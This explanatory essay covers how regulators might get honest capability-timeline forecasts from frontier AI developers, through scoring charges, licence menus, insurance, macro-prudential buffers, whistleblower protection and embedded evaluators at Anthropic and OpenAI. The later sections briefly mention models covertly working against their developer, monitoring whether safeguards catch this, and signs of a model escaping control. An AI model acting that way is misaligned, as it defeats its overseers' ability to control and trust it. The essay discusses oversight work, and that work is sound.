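No regulator uses the following rule, and its numbers are invented. A developer reports a date for reaching a tier. The developer pays *u* for each month the tier arrives before that date, because the regulator wasn't ready, and *o* for each month it arrives after, because the regulator prepared too soon. The developer also privately gains *w* for each month it adds to the reported date, because later dates bring lighter rules.

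Consider a developer that moves its reported date back by a month. Let F be the chance that the tier will have arrived by the reported date. With probability F, the extra month costs the developer *u*. Otherwise it saves *o*. In both cases it gains *w*, so a later date pays as long as

w + o(1 − F) > uF

The developer stops when the two sides are equal, which gives

F = (o + w)/(u + o)

As with the Soviet bonus, the regulator gets a quantile. Suppose *u* is €3 million and *o* is €1 million, and the developer thinks the tier is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months.

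| Gain from each month's delay in the reported date (w) | Chance of arrival by the reported date | Reported date |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 25% | Month 6 |
| €1 million | 50% | Month 12 |
| €3 million | 100% | Month 24 |

If the developer gains €3 million for each month it delays the forecast date, it names the latest possible date, whatever date it privately expects between the earliest and the latest. A developer that wants to impress investors has a negative *w*. If it loses €1 million for each month it delays the forecast date, F falls to zero and it announces that the tier is imminent.

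The answer "month 12" could come from a developer with a gain of €1 million a month and a 24-month range, or from one with no such gain that expects the tier at any time in the next 48 months, and the regulator can't tell which. If the regulator knew the gain, *w*, it could charge the developer that amount for each month of delay in the reported date, just as the mayor deducted the weather forecaster's kickback. But *w* depends on the developer's finances and on the next election, and the developer knows it better than the regulator does.

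Larger charges make the developer's report more truthful. If the regulator multiplies both charges by ten, a developer with a *w* of €3 million reports about month 8, by which the milestone has a 32.5% chance of arriving, instead of month 24. But larger charges also give the developer more reason to move the milestone.

Suppose a developer has reported that it will reach the tier in month 12. If it could get there in month 9, it pays €9 million for doing so and nothing if it waits until month 12. If it won't be ready until month 15, it will pay €3 million, which it can avoid by cutting three months of testing. A safety regulator may not mind the delay in the first case, but it will object to the cut in testing in the second.

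The regulator can remove the reward for rushing by paying the developer €1 million for each additional month the tier takes to arrive. This payment cancels the charge for lateness, and since it doesn't depend on the reported date, it doesn't change which date is best to report. But the payment makes hiding a model more profitable. A developer that reaches the tier in month 9 and conceals it until month 12 now gains €12 million instead of €9 million. If it conceals the model until month 15, it no longer loses €3 million for the extra three months. The repaired quadratic score had the same drawback.

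### Forecasts that depend on computing power

The biggest change in a developer's plans is often how much computing power it uses, so a regulator could ask for separate forecasts for different amounts. For example, a developer might see a 30% chance of reaching a tier by the end of 2027 if it triples the computing power it uses for training, and a 60% chance if it uses ten times as much. If it has a 50% chance of doing each, its overall forecast is 45%.

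If the regulator asks for only one number, the developer can plausibly assume the smaller expansion and report 30%. With both numbers, the regulator can check chip orders and electricity contracts to see which forecast applies. It can also compare companies that plan to spend different amounts.

The regulator will see only one of the forecasts tested. The consultant exploited the same problem when she lied about the software design that the company wouldn't build. A regulator considering a limit on computing power would want to know how much safer a threefold expansion is than a tenfold one. A developer that opposed the limit could claim that the smaller expansion would reach the tier just as soon. If this claim was false but persuaded the regulator to drop the limit, nobody would find out. Choosing the limit at random would restore the developer's incentive to be honest, but no government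 is likely to do that.

A regulator could partly address this by asking developers to predict the results of smaller training runs that will happen anyway, such as the test scores of a model trained with a tenth of the final computing power. The results arrive within months and show whether the developer's forecasting methods work. These predictions are less useful if progress comes from better research, and faster growth in computing power apparently didn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. A developer could also give forecasts for different rates of research progress, but outsiders would find that progress much harder to measure than the number of chips.

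### An estimate the developer can't influence

Ofgem's experience suggests that a regulator needs its own estimate and should settle on it before reading the company's. For AI, the obvious source for that estimate is the other developers' projections. If there are five developers, the regulator could judge each one's projection against the average of the other four. A company that added 12 months to its projected date would then leave its own benchmark unchanged. If the benchmark were the average of all five, the same change would move it by 2.4 months.

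This works badly if all five want lighter rules, because each could add a year to its forecast without standing out. They wouldn't need a secret agreement, since the EU Code already lets them consider joint forecasts. The leading company may also have good reason to differ from the rest, and its forecast matters most. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence when a forecast differs greatly from the others, rather than penalise the gap automatically.

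Insurers might supply risk estimates backed by their own money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm instead of encouraging carelessness. An insurer that covers a developer's catastrophic risks loses money if it underestimates them, so it has a reason to inspect the company, set premiums according to what it finds, and refuse claims if the company broke the policy's terms. Trout thinks this could work for frontier AI, but that to get the best version, the government would have to require insurance specifically for catastrophes, encourage developers to form a specialised insurer together, and forbid each developer from owning its own insurer.

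Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company didn't fund the research, and the article also covers cases where insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. An insurer owned by the developers it covers might share their preference for late dates. A premium also combines the chance of an accident with its cost, so a regulator couldn't infer an arrival date from it. But a sudden rise in premiums would give the regulator a warning from someone other than the developer.

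### Letting developers choose their obligations

A regulator could also learn from what developers choose, as utility regulators tried to do with menus of contracts. For example, a developer could choose between full safeguards, which would cost it €20 million this year, and a lighter regime, which would cost €5 million plus a fine of €50 million if the developer reached the next tier within the year.

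| Developer's private chance of reaching the tier | Full safeguards | Lighter regime, including the average fine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20m | €10m | Lighter regime |
| 60% | €20m | €35m | Full safeguards |

The two options cost the same when the chance is 30%, so the regulator can infer from the choice whether the developer thinks the chance is above or below 30%. Nobody has to prove what the developer believed, and the developer can't give a vague answer.

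This regulator accepts up to a 30% chance that a dangerous model will arrive without full safeguards. To lower that to 5%, it would have to raise the fine to €300 million, which would give developers a strong reason to hide a dangerous model. The regulator also needs to know roughly what the safeguards cost. If they cost the second developer €40 million instead of €20 million, that developer would choose the lighter regime despite its 60% chance of producing a dangerous model. Ofgem gave up its menu even though it had decades of records on cables and substations.

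Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) show in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that some rules can't be enforced through a menu of licences. In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which sets how much it can earn based on its model's results in the regulator's tests. The regulator wants every developer that breaks its rule to expect a loss under every licence, and every developer that complies to expect a profit under at least one. The paper proves that this is possible only if no mixture of failing results would pass and a technical condition on borderline cases holds.

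Suppose a rule requires a medical model to be more than 70% accurate for men and for women. One model is 90% accurate for men and 60% for women, and another is the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that picks one at random for each patient gets 75% for both groups and passes. If a developer would lose money on a licence with either model, it would also lose money with the mixture, because the mixture's expected earnings are the average of the two. So a licence that keeps both bad models out also keeps out an honest model that is 75% accurate for both groups. Checklists often have this flaw, since a developer can fail them in several ways. The regulator can tighten the rule until no mixture of failing models passes, but it then loses some compliant developers.

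Singh and colleagues tested their approach on rules about fairness and models that rely on misleading patterns in data. Their theorem also applies to dated forecasts. Suppose a regulator wants developers to report dates with a 40% to 60% chance of arrival, and sees only whether each tier arrives in time. A developer whose dates are always far too late has an arrival rate of 100%, and one whose dates are always far too early has a rate of 0%. An equal mix of the two has a rate of 50%, so no set of licences can exclude both developers and keep the honest forecasters.

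A regulator could use a one-sided rule, such as a licence that costs €75 million and pays €100 million if the tier has *not* arrived by the reported date. The licence is profitable only if the chance of arrival by then is below 25%, so the rule would discourage dates that are too late. A developer could still satisfy it by claiming that the tier is only weeks away, so the regulator would also need some cost for false alarms, like *o* in the earlier example. The developer could also delay or hide the model, because the theorem assumes that the test results honestly show what the developer has.

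### Internal forecasts and the people who write them

Companies that spend billions on chips years in advance must already have some idea of what they will get. A law could require them to hand over their internal forecasts and fine them for holding any back. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on misleading estimates, because investigators would only have to show that a document existed and that the company didn't submit it, rather than prove what anyone believed.

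Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes banning intentionally false or materially misleading statements in required disclosures. It would also fine developers that fail to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report serious incidents, and the fines would grow with global revenue and repeated violations. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, detailed enough for readers to reach roughly the conclusion they would reach with all the company's information. However, none of the proposed duties requires developers to say when they expect their next dangerous capability, so a developer could comply fully without disclosing its forecasts.

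A duty to share internal forecasts might stop people from writing them down. Lawyers could tell staff to discuss timelines only in conversation, or a company could keep one cautious forecast for the regulator and another for planning. Either practice would be hard to keep up for long, since the people who approve a data centre need figures to justify it. The regulator could ask specifically for the forecasts behind large purchases and fundraising, since a company can't easily do without those forecasts.

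Employees can make such evasion riskier by reporting it. If hiding a forecast is worth $100 million to a company and investigators have a 10% chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter the company. If protecting employees who report raises that chance to 40%, a fine of just over $250 million is enough.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers as part of an approach it calls "trust but verify", together with outside evaluations and legal protection for the evaluators. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal reporting channels, forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith, and ban contracts that stop them from going to the authorities. To help with forecasts, these protections would have to cover someone who reports a misleading timeline before anything dangerous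 has happened.

Staff have their own biases. Many own shares, which gives them some of the company's motives, and an employee who wants stricter rules has a reason to name an early date. An anonymous survey of all staff wouldn't necessarily give a better forecast. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report's use of a staff survey, citing the sample size and the framing and lack of detail of the questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff can probably help a regulator more by telling it which documents to request than by supplying the forecast.

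### Rules fixed in advance

If an honest early date brings stricter rules, developers face the ratchet effect before they have built the model. A regulator could publish each tier's obligations in advance and promise to apply them only when a model reaches that tier. An early forecast would then have no direct downside for the developer. In the worked example, this would bring *w* close to zero, and small charges would be enough to get a useful date.

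The regulator could still use the forecast to hire specialists, prepare tests and warn hospitals or power companies. It would give up the power to act against the developer because of the forecast alone, and giving that up may be hard to defend. If a company reported a 70% chance of reaching a tier within three months and had no plan to protect the model from thieves, few governments would wait. Developers know this, so they might not believe a promise without exceptions. The regulator could set out the exceptions in advance, for example by allowing emergency action only if its own tests also show a serious risk.

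US developers have especially little reason to trust such promises while Congress may still write the main law. They also can't know whether legislators will use today's estimates to decide which companies the law should cover.

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes tightening rules largely by formula, as bank regulators have done since the 2008 financial crisis. Banks must hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Similarly, under the proposal, developers would have to add safeguards for models they use internally when capabilities surge across the industry. These "buffers" could include isolating a model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or arranging more independent tests.

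The size of a model's buffer would depend on three measures:

- **Compute at risk** multiplies the model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach counts for 40% of its training compute.
- **Testing hours** count the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and deeper access. An hour with full access to the model's internals might count five times as much as an hour with an ordinary user's access.
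- **Robustness** measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A separate index would track how fast compute at risk is growing across the most important developers, and respond to test results that cross thresholds set in advance. Because the index covers the industry, a single company has less to gain by understating its progress. With five developers of equal size, one that grows by 50% adds 10 percentage points to the industry's growth. But if the leader accounts for half the total, the same growth adds 25 points, so the leader has more to gain by hiding it.

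Companies have a stronger incentive to game the buffers for their own models. A company that persuades the regulator that a model's autonomy is 0.4 instead of 0.8 halves the compute at risk. Mehta mostly relies on recent measurements because they are harder to game than single thresholds, and would have outsiders do some of the testing. Developers also have a reason to let outsiders in, because outsiders' hours count for more in the testing measure and so reduce the buffer a developer needs.

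Mehta's clearinghouse would collect reports on dangerous capabilities, security failures and signs that a model is escaping control, and pass them to independent teams with plans prepared in advance. The regulator would depend less on forecasts because it would learn sooner what companies already have. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. Neither of the US agencies that Mehta suggests for the job can currently force a developer to report.

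### Evaluators inside the company

Charges, menus and buffers all require the regulator to know when a tier has arrived, and an evaluator working inside the company is in the best position to find out. Until autumn 2026, outside reviewers often had much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but readers had to trust that Anthropic would have treated a harsher review the same way.

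On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. METR was the first to receive "employee-like access", and Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

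Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR can disclose that it did so and whether any conclusions depended heavily on the redacted material.

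METR's November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration tested these terms. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a 4 December reply, White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Inside access let an evaluator see the evidence, but it doesn't yet let legislators see it when they ask.

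Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes pilots with four organisations. The terms come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compares all four pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

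| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
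| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of non-public information. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

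Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but he agrees that they don't meet the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

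Two of the restrictions matter most to a regulator interested in timelines. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a developer will often reach a new tier with an internal model first. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

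Under its agreement, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could add the regulator as a recipient, under the same duty of confidentiality. The EU Code already sets a precedent by giving the AI Office unredacted access to signatories' frameworks. Companies may still object that governments leak or that officials might pass secrets to a national champion.

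A company that can choose its evaluators may pick the most lenient ones. In its framework, Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund so that they don't depend on the company they are judging. Random assignment needs more qualified evaluators than now exist. METR, for example, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Access alone doesn't make an evaluator good. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

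The OpenAI pilots focus on how models behave and how well the company monitors them, and their published aims don't include checking its timelines. A regulator could also ask an evaluator whether the dates the company reports match the ones it uses to plan. A yes-or-no answer would reveal few trade secrets, and METR did something similar when it compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports. To answer reliably, the evaluator would have to see plans for buying chips and raising money as well as safety documents. It would also have to talk freely to the staff who made those plans, because a company that wanted to mislead the regulator could avoid writing down its real forecast.
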